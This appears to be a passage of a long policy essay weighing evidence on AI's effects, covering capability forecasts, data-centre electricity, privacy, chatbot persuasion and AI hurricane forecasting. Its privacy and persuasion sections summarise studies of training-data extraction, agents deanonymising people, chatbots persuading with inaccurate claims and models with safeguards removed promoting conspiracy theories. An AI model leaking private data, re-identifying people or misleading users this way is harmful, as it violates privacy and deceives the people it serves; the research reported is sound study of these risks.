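A shortage of data, energy or investment could lead to one of the slower paths, and AI that speeds up AI research could lead to the fastest. Bengio and colleagues call all the paths plausible but give no probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether the fastest has a 2% or a 40% chance.

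Later evidence makes the slower paths less likely than they seemed in February. Bengio and colleagues cited a study in which the length of software tasks that AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months. In the UN panel's chart, the doubling time has been about 4.6 months since October 2024. Over four years, the first rate multiplies task length by about 116 (2 to the power of 48/7), and the second by about 1,400. If the trend lasted that long, a system that starts with half-hour tasks would reach tasks of about seven working days at the first rate and about four months at the second.

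One forecast in the safety report went out of date within five months. Experts had given a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would solve 75% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test. In July the UN panel reported a top score of 88% on the test.

All the paths describe AI capabilities, and knowing which one we're on would leave much of the argument about jobs unresolved. The UN panel cites a survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters who estimated AI's contribution to US productivity under different rates of AI progress. Most of the disagreement was between people who were considering the same rate but had different views of how the economy would absorb AI.

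### How an effect can leave a list

The 2025 edition of the safety report also covered bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues dropped these four topics in 2026. They explain in a footnote that they narrowed the report to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the UN panel. The change was not based on any finding that AI had become less biased or used less energy.

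Their other reason was that an assessment is most useful where scientific understanding is weakest. This is a reasonable way to allocate experts' time, but it means a harm can be dropped because people understand it well. The resulting list gives a misleading picture of what AI does, so someone who compared the two editions without reading the footnote might conclude that bias was no longer a problem.

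Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* notes that the new edition has much less on discrimination, but wrongly lists the environment among the threats the report covers. The mistake is understandable because the 2026 edition does discuss electricity, though Bengio and colleagues treat it mainly as a possible limit on AI progress. The previous edition treated power generation as part of an environmental harm.

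Five months later the UN panel reported growing evidence of discrimination by poorly designed AI, growing environmental impacts and a "formidable challenge" to privacy. It left out autonomous weapons because the General Assembly had limited the panel to non-military matters, a limit that again had nothing to do with how likely or harmful the weapons were.

### Benefits with conditions attached

The UN panel calls the benefits of general-purpose AI "real but conditional on policy and institutional choices". It describes the steps from the technology to access, adoption by organisations, diffusion through the economy and finally economic outcomes. The process can fail at any step. A hospital with access to a good diagnostic system may gain nothing from it if the staff can't use it or nobody is available to treat the patients it identifies. AI screening for eye disease in India worked well partly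 because a care network was already following up patients.

Companies have to pay for training, better data and new ways of working before they produce more, so productivity may stay flat or dip before it rises. Economists call this the productivity J-curve. It's a good reason not to dismiss AI because of weak early results, but people can also use it to excuse any disappointing figure, so anyone who relies on it should say when they expect the gains to appear.

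Conditional benefits are hard to place on a scale from certain to uncertain. Suppose an AI system helps 90% of the clinics that have trained staff and good records, but only 30% of clinics have both. If the others gain nothing, the chance that a random clinic benefits is 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%. A successful trial provides evidence for the 90% figure, but the 30% figure depends on budgets and politics. The conditions also vary widely between countries. More than half of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates use AI, compared with under 10% in many poorer economies, and a quarter of the world's population is still offline.

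Harms also depend on conditions. A chatbot is less dangerous to a suicidal teenager if it stops the role play and refers them to a person who can help. Calling only the benefits conditional could make the harms seem more inevitable than they are.

The panel also sorts AI's future by time, in a short list of "possible future artificial intelligence trajectories".

| Period | Main entries |
|---|---|
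| Short-term | Larger models; mainstream use of reasoning models; early agents that handle real tasks |
| Medium-term | Causal reasoning; networks of agents; AI combined with robotics; better tools for understanding models; established governance frameworks |
| Long-term | Self-improving agents; exponential acceleration; AI as an economic actor; convergence with quantum computing and biotechnology |

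Nearly all of these are capabilities or technical developments. The only clear change in society is AI becoming an economic actor, and people would have to build the governance frameworks. The list doesn't include unemployment, disease or pollution, so it doesn't show when to expect AI's benefits or harms.

It also has no dates, so "medium-term" could mean 2028 or 2040. Some short-term entries had arguably happened already. For example, five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had described reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, as mainstream.

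### Acting early or waiting

Both reports describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before they have enough evidence may adopt rules that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting may leave people unprotected. This resembles the Collingridge dilemma, but emphasizes that evidence arrives more slowly than new AI systems.

When UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched the panel's report, he told governments "do not wait", because the more AI advances without shared rules, the less say they and their people will have (UN News, 2026). Another reason to act early is that some decisions can't be reversed. Once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) for anyone to download, nobody can recall them, even if evidence later emerges that the model helps people make weapons.

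The case for waiting is that early rules can be wrong and hard to remove. A government that read the first studies of young workers might have taxed AI or paid for a large retraining programme. If the real cause was too much hiring during the pandemic, the tax would have slowed a useful technology without helping those workers. Bengio and colleagues also report mixed evidence on whether retraining works. Technical rules can also become obsolete. At the upper end of current estimates, developers in 2030 could match a given model's capabilities with a tenth to a hundredth of the computing power, so a law that covered only models using more than a fixed amount would miss many of the systems it was written for.

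Which case is stronger depends on the effect. Employment statistics come out every month, and a government can usually still help people who have lost their jobs, so waiting another year for better evidence may be worthwhile. With an engineered pathogen, however, the first conclusive evidence could be an epidemic.

Waiting also helps only if someone is collecting the evidence. AI companies keep much of what they know about their systems private, and the UN panel points out that government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. Requiring companies to report serious incidents, or to give statistical agencies data on how people use AI, would be useful on either view. Without such measures, governments could wait for years and learn little, and the measures are fairly easy to repeal if they prove unnecessary.

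## Electricity use

People probably describe growing electricity use as near, certain and bad more often than any other effect of AI, although the 2026 safety report dropped the environment as a topic. That description combines three claims: consumption is rising, it will rise by a particular amount, and the rise will do harm. The evidence is strongest for the first and weakest for the third.

### Where the current figure comes from

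Most of the numbers in this debate come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (April 2026), the IEA estimated that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* put the world's total consumption in 2025 at 28,600 TWh, so data centres used about 1.7% of it.

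People tend to treat the 485 TWh as a measurement, but it comes from a model, because nobody collects meter readings from every data centre. The IEA starts with the number of servers that manufacturers have shipped and estimates how much power each one draws:

average power = (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation + idle power

If a server draws 10 kilowatts at full load and 2 when idle, it averages 6.8 kilowatts at 60% utilisation (2 + 0.6 × 8). The IEA adds the electricity used by storage and network equipment, then multiplies the total by a factor for cooling and other overheads. That factor averaged 1.38 in 2025, which raises the estimate from 352 TWh for the equipment to about 485 TWh for the buildings. Some inputs are rough. For example, the IEA applies American estimates of server lifespan and utilisation to the whole world.

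Company data cover only about a quarter of the 2024 total. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet together used 110 TWh that year, and the IEA had to work out Amazon's share from its water figures.

The 485 TWh also includes email, banking and video streaming. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres, which have large numbers of specialised chips, to use about 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025. They therefore used at most about 155 TWh in 2025, or roughly half a percent of the world's electricity. This is only a rough figure for AI, because ordinary data centres can run AI too. But AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, and no plausible error in the model would turn that increase into a decline.

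### How far the projections move

In its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, the IEA projected that data centres would use 1,000 TWh by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about 75% of the increase (Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026)). The increase is 515 TWh, so AI's part is about 385 TWh. The implied annual growth rate is

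(1,000 ÷ 485)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 0.156

or 15.6%. That is slightly slower than the 17% growth of 2025, which would lead to about 1,060 TWh if it continued. Consumption can therefore double by 2030 without growing any faster than it already does.

The 1,000 TWh figure comes from the "stated policies" scenario, in which governments carry out the policies they have announced, as Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026) explains. The IEA doesn't present the figure as a prediction. *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, the IEA's summary of the previous year's Outlook, describes scenarios, "none of which is a forecast".

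The central projection for data centre electricity demand in 2030 has been fairly stable. It was 945 TWh in April 2025, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025), and the same a year later, before rising by about 6% in November. The April 2026 report has four cases.

| Case | 2030 (TWh) | 2035 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Headwinds: slower adoption, less investment | 833 | 942 |
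| High efficiency: same demand, leaner AI | 868 | 1,013 |
| Base | 945 | 1,193 |
| Lift-off: stronger adoption, fewer bottlenecks | 1,008 | 1,637 |

The top of the range has moved much more than the middle. In the 2025 report's lift-off case, consumption tripled by 2030, to roughly 1,250 TWh. The IEA lowered that figure because the industry can't get parts and grid connections quickly enough. Transformers take two to three years to arrive, gas turbines take about five, and a grid connection can take five to ten. Then, seven months later, the IEA's central projection was nearly equal to April's highest case. Although 1,000 TWh is a round number, this suggests that the top of April's range was too low.

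The IEA does not assign probabilities to the cases, so actual consumption could fall outside all of them. It also reports that growth in 2025 matched its projection, but this is a weak test of the projection because the same kind of model produced both numbers.

Electricity consumption rises by at least 72% by 2030 in every case. A collapse in investment could push it below the headwinds case. The IEA estimates that the build-out needs $3.9 trillion between 2026 and 2030, more than AI companies can pay for themselves, and investors became more cautious in late 2025. Even after a collapse, though, companies would probably keep running the servers they had already bought. That consumption will rise by 2030 is about as safe as any claim about that year can be, but the amount is uncertain by a fifth in 2030 and by nearly three quarters in 2035.

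### Less per query, more in total

Google reported in 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours, after a 33-fold reduction in twelve months. If people sent ten billion prompts a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, and each used 1 watt-hour, about four times Google's figure, the total would be 3.65 terawatt-hours a year, less than 1% of the electricity data centres use.

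This measurement is good evidence that an ordinary question to a chatbot uses very little electricity, but it is poor evidence about AI as a whole because it covers only text prompts, not video, and excludes the electricity used to train the model. A median also doesn't reflect the heaviest uses. If 99 prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and one uses 100, the median is 0.24 but the average is 1.24.

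The IEA roughly estimates that openly available models use between 0.05 watt-hours for a text answer from a medium-sized model and 50 watt-hours for an agent that reasons through a task in several steps. Both figures count only the electricity used by the main chips.

Total electricity use can rise even as use per query falls. Suppose a company handles a billion text prompts a day at 0.24 watt-hours each, or 240 megawatt-hours a day. A year later, each prompt needs a tenth as much energy and people send three times as many, so prompts now use 72 megawatt-hours a day. But customers have also started giving agents ten million tasks a day at 50 watt-hours each, which adds 500 megawatt-hours. The company now uses 572 megawatt-hours a day, more than twice as much as before, although its average per request has fallen from 0.24 to 0.19 watt-hours.

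Efficiency also encourages use by making it cheaper, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. It is hard to say how strong this effect will be for AI. The IEA points out that none of the companies that have published electricity use per query has said how much of its planned capacity is for training, video or agents. That breakdown would be more useful for predicting total electricity use than another figure for a single prompt.

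### Emissions and water

The climate effect of a kilowatt-hour depends on its source. The IEA expects that by 2030 gas will supply about 60% of the electricity for AI data centres in the United States, coal will supply around half in China, and renewables will supply nearly 70% of data centres' electricity in the European Union (Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*). Coal emits roughly twice as much carbon dioxide per unit of electricity as gas. Counting only those two fuels, a Chinese AI data centre would emit about 1.7 times as much as an American one for the same work (0.5 × 2 against 0.6 × 1).

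The IEA projects that data centres' emissions will rise by 70% by 2030 (Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Their electricity use is projected to double, so emissions per kilowatt-hour would have to fall by about 15%. In April the IEA expected data centres' emissions to reach around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the power sector's total.

Averages like these can miss the extra emissions that a new data centre causes. The Trump administration has pushed to delay the closure of US coal plants to meet data centre demand, according to Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026). If a coal plant stays open because of a new data centre, the extra emissions come from coal, even if the region gets most of its electricity from gas. Technology companies have signed contracts for renewable electricity equal to almost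 half of the sector's current consumption. These contracts help pay for new wind and solar farms, but a data centre with a solar contract still needs another source at night.

Electricity use is also partly a long-term impact on Clarke and Whittlestone's definition. The electricity is used now, but some of the carbon dioxide from generating it will stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so much of the damage will fall on people who aren't born yet.

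Water use is harder to summarise in a global total. Many data centres cool their equipment by evaporating water, and many power stations need water too. Cooling without evaporation saves water but usually takes more electricity. The harm also depends on location, since a data centre that might do little damage drawing on a full river could compete with farms and households for water in a dry region.

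### Grids and prices

According to the IEA's April report, data centres account for slightly less than 10% of the growth in world electricity demand to 2030. About 80% of the growth comes from emerging and developing economies, mostly from industry, buildings and transport, according to PV Tech's *Electricity demand to grow rapidly in ‘new era’ for energy, says IEA* (2026). In the United States, however, data centres account for about half of the growth.

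Data centres' electricity use is even more concentrated within countries. The IEA found that they use as much as 20–30% of the electricity in the states and metropolitan areas where they cluster. In Alberta, Canada, developers asked to connect 16 gigawatts, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator temporarily capped connections at 1.2 gigawatts. All the data centres in Africa used 1.6 TWh in 2025, a third of one percent of the world total.

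Requests for grid connections exceed what developers will build. In Texas, the queue of large users waiting for a connection, mostly data centres, grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 in January 2026. The state's record demand is 85 gigawatts. Developers often apply in several places for the same project. Local opposition also blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025.

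Whether a new data centre raises other people's bills depends largely on how much spare capacity the grid has. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year to run and delivers 10 TWh, so its customers pay a grid charge of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If data centres add 2 TWh without requiring new equipment, the charge falls to 8.3 cents. If they require another $400 million a year of lines and transformers, the charge rises to 11.7 cents.

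The evidence fits both possibilities. The IEA compared American states and several other markets between 2019 and 2024 and found no clear link between growth in demand and retail prices, though such averages could hide local increases. Prices for future electricity contracts in Texas were fairly flat through 2030, which suggests that traders expected supply to keep up. But in the regional market that includes Virginia, the price of reserving power-station capacity hit its legal maximum in successive auctions, and the market's independent monitor named expected data centre demand as a key factor. Customers there can therefore pay more now because of planned data centres that are never built.

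Governments can decide who bears the cost. Virginia's regulators have approved a separate tariff for very large users from January 2027, with minimum charges and exit fees, so that other customers are less likely to pay for equipment that a data centre's operator requested but didn't use.

The environmental harm is therefore much less certain than the electricity use. The experts who gave a 12% chance of catastrophic environmental harm by 2030, even with mitigation, had to make assumptions about fuels, locations and policies as well as electricity use.

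### Could AI save more energy than it uses?

AI can also reduce energy use. In eight European countries, AI manages heating and cooling devices in 250,000 buildings and can cut demand by 2 gigawatts when the grid is under stress. In Brazil, a tool that predicts conditions inside blast furnaces helps steelmakers use less fuel. The IEA estimates that adopting known uses like these across whole sectors could save 13.5 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption.

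That equals 3,750 TWh, or about three times what data centres would use that year in the base case. Measured simply as energy, the savings would offset data centres' use if the world achieved only a third of them. The break-even point would be higher if measured in fuel, because a gas-fired power station burns about two units of gas for each unit of electricity. In the 2025 edition of its analysis, the IEA also suggested that widespread use of AI could reduce greenhouse gas emissions overall (e-mc2.gr's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels*).

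AI is already consuming electricity, but most of the expected savings have yet to happen. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* makes this comparison in its title. The savings estimate assumes high adoption within ten years, but the IEA says most successes so far are individual cases. Energy companies lack people with digital skills, their data are fragmented, and many utilities earn a regulated return on physical equipment, which gives them little reason to buy cheaper software that would do the same job.

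Energy savings can also lead to more consumption. If AI makes driving or heating cheaper, people may do more of it. AI also helps companies find and extract oil and gas. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI could add between 6 and 19 exajoules to energy demand in 2035, and the upper end of that range would more than cancel the savings.

The savings are also hard to weigh against the data centres' electricity use because many of the tools that save energy are small, specialised models. These typically need many orders of magnitude less energy than the large general-purpose models behind most of the growth in that use. A steelmaker could use the blast furnace tool even if nobody built another giant data centre. The savings are a good reason to use AI in steelworks and buildings, but a much weaker reason to accept the electricity use of chatbots and video generators.

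The IEA warns against adding these estimates together, because it has the most confidence in its figures for data centres, less in the potential savings and very little in the effect of growth. Its main scenarios include only the data centre figures, which is reasonable for planning power stations but does not show whether AI will raise or lower the world's total energy use.

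## Privacy and manipulation

Lost privacy and manipulation, unlike electricity use, have no known unit of measurement. Each term also covers several effects, some already happening and others guesses about what governments, companies and criminals might do with better AI.

### Private facts in training data

Language models learn by predicting text, and they memorise some of that text word for word. If the training data includes someone's home address, a user may be able to make the model repeat it. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes the standard test, which uses a passage of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from the training data. Researchers give the model the first 50 tokens and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. Models memorise nowhere near all of their training data, but researchers have extracted text even from commercial products such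 as ChatGPT.

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which attackers who could only send prompts extracted hundreds of training passages, including rare and sensitive ones. Larger models memorise more, and passages that appear many times in the training data are easier to extract. Private individuals therefore have some protection, since their address may appear only once on the web, while a famous novel appears thousands of times.

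A model that outputs a training passage hasn't necessarily memorised it. Capable models also copy text from the prompt and can guess predictable sentences. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore recommends also testing the model on comparable passages from outside its training data. If a model completed 8% of the training passages and 7% of the others, memorisation would explain only about one percentage point of the 8%.

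Commercial models can leak training data, but the evidence comes mainly from researchers who attacked them. The memorisation lawsuits mentioned in *Extracting books from production language models* concern copyrighted works rather than people's secrets.

### Working out who wrote something

Models can also infer facts that nobody stated. Someone who posts about a tram strike, a thesis deadline and the cost of childcare has revealed roughly where they live, what they do and that they probably have a small child. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) tests this by telling a model to act as an expert investigator and infer a writer's personal attributes from meaning, context and style. It uses the same prompts on the original and anonymised text, because removing names may leave many other clues.

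Other research examines whether AI can identify people as well as guess their attributes. *AgentDoxx* (2026) studies AI agents that use web search to re-identify people from anonymised text. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) cites a paper by Tianshi Li, who used agents to re-identify participants in interviews that Anthropic had published. This result is stronger evidence than a test on invented profiles because the participants were real.

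A patient investigator could always identify one person. If each identification took five hours, identifying a million people would take 2,500 investigators a year, but a model could make it cheap. The model could also name the wrong people. If it is right about 90% of the people it names, a list of a million names includes 100,000 mistakes.

The evidence for inference also comes from studies. We don't know how often people use inference outside studies, partly because a stalker has no reason to report it and a victim may never learn how the stalker found them.

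### Surveillance by governments

Surveillance is the privacy harm with the best evidence of actual use. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes it among the operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Anthropic banned every account tied to the surveillance it uncovered. In Mali, however, the government ran its surveillance platform locally with other models. A ban by one developer may therefore only slow a government that can download a good enough model from another.

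These cases prove that governments use AI for surveillance, but they don't show how many people governments are watching. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic said its published cases were the most notable ones rather than typical misuse. Anthropic can also see only what people do with its own models.

The largest form of this harm would be a government monitoring nearly everyone. Governments have long been able to record a whole population's messages, but people had to read them. AI could read them instead and pass on only those that interest the police. The published cases don't establish that any government has done this.

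### Why a loss of privacy can matter decades later

People can't change their medical history or who their parents are the way they can change a stolen password. Once such facts have been copied, the person they describe usually can't tell who has the copy or make them delete it.

Old data can also become more revealing. In August 2006 the internet company AOL released a large collection of its users' searches, with numbers in place of their names. Anyone who kept a copy can now give it to a language model and ask who the users were. Text that is anonymous in 2026 may be identifiable in 2046, so people can't judge the risk of publishing it by what today's tools can do.

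The people who hold the data may change too. Suppose a 20-year-old who trusts the company and the current government tells a chatbot about their religion, their sexuality or an illegal border crossing. Thirty years later, another company may own the records, and another government may punish what the first one tolerated. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry about a slower change in privacy norms.

These concerns all rest on good arguments, but the size of the harm is unknown because nobody has followed people for decades after they shared private information with a chatbot.

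### How far chatbots move opinions

Bengio and colleagues describe manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion as changing their minds with honest arguments. Researchers disagree about the boundary between the two. Most experiments measure only how much opinions change, so a large effect could come from either.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025, is one of the largest of these studies. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI model for about nine minutes. The experiments covered 707 political issues and 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. On average, people ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than a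 control group that had no persuasive conversation. This is a shift along the rating scale and doesn't mean that 9.4% of people changed their vote.

Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring an AI model's arguments to each person added less than half a point to their persuasive effect, a small gain given how much people worry about personalised propaganda. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Telling the model to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. The researchers trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least twelve candidate replies. This raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as a version of GPT-4o, so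 companies with huge data centres aren't the only ones that can build persuasive AI.

The most persuasive models were also less accurate. The researchers estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, prompt and training.

| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the model's side | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Movement among people who had disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
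| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives about 0.9 inaccurate claims in an average conversation and 6.6 in the most persuasive ones. But the inaccuracy was probably a by-product of making many claims, which seems to be how models persuade. Models that make more claims also get more of them wrong. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive.

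People don't seem to notice when a conversation partner makes false claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied. AI also out-persuaded a group of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. After extra coaching, the debaters could tie with AI, but only when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did.

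The researchers asked people for their opinions again after five to ten months, typically ten. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. It's impressive that a 14-minute chat still had any effect, but a campaign that wanted a large effect on election day would have to talk to people shortly before the election, or repeatedly.

Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, the AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Providing information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. The effect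 on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Experiments that measure only opinions may therefore miss much of what a campaign could do with AI, because they don't show whether it gets existing supporters to act.

### Campaigns in the real world

AI developers have documented many covert campaigns. In August 2026 OpenAI described one from Russia that promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts whose website listed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere online. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States.

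Influence campaigns and surveillance can be part of the same work. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a user associated with Chinese law enforcement with a plan to discredit Japan's prime minister. The user also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations. OpenAI inferred from these reports a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent.

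Such campaigns may be large without being effective. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI reports that some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them probably mattered most.

Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that real-world use of AI to influence people is documented but not yet widespread. They found little evidence that people widely shared content from AI-powered influence operations, and they cite an estimate that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is AI-generated. That figure is probably too low, because somebody has to recognise a post as AI-generated before counting it. Developers also see only part of each campaign, since the people behind it may use several companies' models, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting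 malicious uses of AI* (2026). The later cases don't overturn the conclusion, because they provide little evidence of how many people's minds the campaigns changed.

### From conversations to elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment closer to a real election, in which more than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). This is less than half the average effect in the British experiments, perhaps because people have firmer views about famous candidates than about single policies.

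It's tempting to apply such a number to the whole electorate, but the participants were in a study, and most voters have no reason to spend six minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that the effect of a message on society depends on how many people it reaches as well as on how far it moves each of them. As a rough model,

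average effect on the electorate = share of people reached × effect per person

If a campaign gets 2% of voters to have a conversation that moves them by 9.4 points, the average shift across all voters is 0.19 points. A video that moves people by only half a point would produce a larger average shift (0.25 points) if half of all voters watched it. If the conversations took place ten months before the vote and their effect faded as it did in the experiment with debaters, only about 0.03 points would remain.

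Both sides of a debate can use chatbots to persuade people, and those who hear both may end up with roughly the views they started with. Bengio and colleagues add that people have more to lose by changing their minds in real life than in an experiment.

These objections apply less to general-purpose chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people already use every week, some of them to talk about politics. If half of all voters discussed politics with a chatbot and a slight bias in the model moved each of them by one point, the average voter would move by half a point, which could decide a close election. The developer wouldn't need to find an audience and might not know about the bias. Biased chatbots therefore seem more likely to have a large effect than fake accounts with few followers.

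AI could plausibly sway an election, but to show that it has, researchers would have to separate its influence from that of the candidates, the economy and the rest of the news, and they can't rerun an election without chatbots. They have even less evidence about whether AI is weakening a society's shared beliefs, although respondents to a World Economic Forum survey ranked misinformation second among global risks for the next two years.

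### Chatbots and conspiracy theories

The same ability can make people's beliefs more accurate. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed to a chatbot, which then argued against it. According to Bengio and colleagues, three exchanges lowered belief by 16.5 points on average among 2,190 participants, and the effect was still there two months later. This surprised many psychologists, who had thought that evidence hardly affects committed believers.

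The same researchers repeated the experiment with more controls in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). In one of its two studies, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about the theory and by only 1.4 after one about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. In the other, they removed possible causes one at a time. The chatbot worked about as well when people knew it was meant to change their minds, when they thought of the conversation as a debate and when its replies were half as long. When the researchers told it to persuade without facts or reasoning, the effect fell from 10.9 points to 3.8. Facts clearly matter most, but friendliness or length might still matter a little, because the study could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points.

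Chatbots are less effective at reducing belief in conspiracy theories when few facts are available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) covers theories about the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations within eleven days of each event lowered belief by about seven points more than a chat about an unrelated topic. The evidence for lasting effects was mixed. People who had discussed the first attempt on Trump were less suspicious about a second one two months later, but those who had discussed Kirk's death were no less suspicious about a shooting at a Michigan church.

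*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), by some of the same researchers, is the main challenge to this optimism. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told chatbots to argue for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief on a 0–100 scale.

| Model | Argued against the theory | Argued for the theory |
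|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

On average, the truth had no consistent advantage. People even trusted AI slightly more after GPT-4o with its safeguards removed argued for a theory than after it argued against one.

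An instruction to be truthful weakened the case for the theories much more than the case against them. It didn't eliminate the effect, because a chatbot can mislead people with true facts by leaving out context. When instructed to promote the theories, GPT-5.2 mostly refused and often argued against them instead, so people who talked to it believed the theories 14 points less. A developer can therefore build a capable model that is hard to misuse in this way, though someone who wants to mislead people can choose another model.

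False beliefs that came from a chatbot were also easy to correct. After GPT-4o with its safeguards removed convinced people of a theory, another conversation corrected the chatbot's false claims, and people's belief in the theory fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. But that correction came immediately, and a real propagandist wouldn't provide one.

Whether this kind of persuasion is good depends on what the chatbot argues for and on who decides what is true. The researchers' fact-checks rated 91% of the participants' theories as false and 2% as true. Arguing against all of them would therefore improve most people's beliefs but mislead the few who had suspected a real conspiracy. A government that wanted to hide a scandal could call it a conspiracy theory and use the same chatbot to make people forget it.

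"Manipulation" therefore covers effects that belong in different categories. Large randomised experiments show that chatbots can change opinions within minutes, sometimes for the better, but whether they will change elections is still a guess. "Loss of privacy" also covers both surveillance that is happening now and harm that today's data may cause in the 2050s. If a survey asks only how likely AI is to cause manipulation or a loss of privacy, two people who agree about all of these effects can still give opposite answers.

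## Benefits in weather forecasting, medicine and education

The evidence for AI's benefits is as uneven as the evidence for its harms. Meteorologists find out within days whether a hurricane forecast was right, while researchers have mostly tested AI's medical skill on simulated patients. In education, the same chatbot can look helpful or harmful depending on whether students can use it during the test.

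### Hurricane forecasts

AI weather models look for patterns in historical records instead of simulating the physics of the atmosphere, as James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, explained to Michigan Public (2025). Their forecasts are easy to score. Meteorologists check the forecast of a storm's track by measuring the distance between the storm's predicted and actual centres, and the forecast of its strength by comparing predicted and actual wind speeds.

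Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports Franklin's scores for the 2026 forecasts in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. Google DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks better than the Hurricane Center's official forecasts, with errors as much as 30% smaller at five days. It had also beaten the official track forecasts at most lead times in 2025. It predicted storm strength only about as well as the official forecasts, and an established method that combines several models and corrects their biases did better than both.

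These figures leave out the European forecasting centre's models and end four days before the usual peak of the Atlantic season. They are still some of the best evidence for any benefit of AI, because forecasters have to commit to a forecast before the storm arrives and can't pick flattering cases afterwards. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, which gives people an extra day to prepare.

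A model can be good at one kind of forecast and bad at another. In 2025, the European centre's AI model predicted storms' tracks well, but a simple average of past storms would have been more accurate than its predictions of their strength. The model's developers introduced a correction in August 2026.

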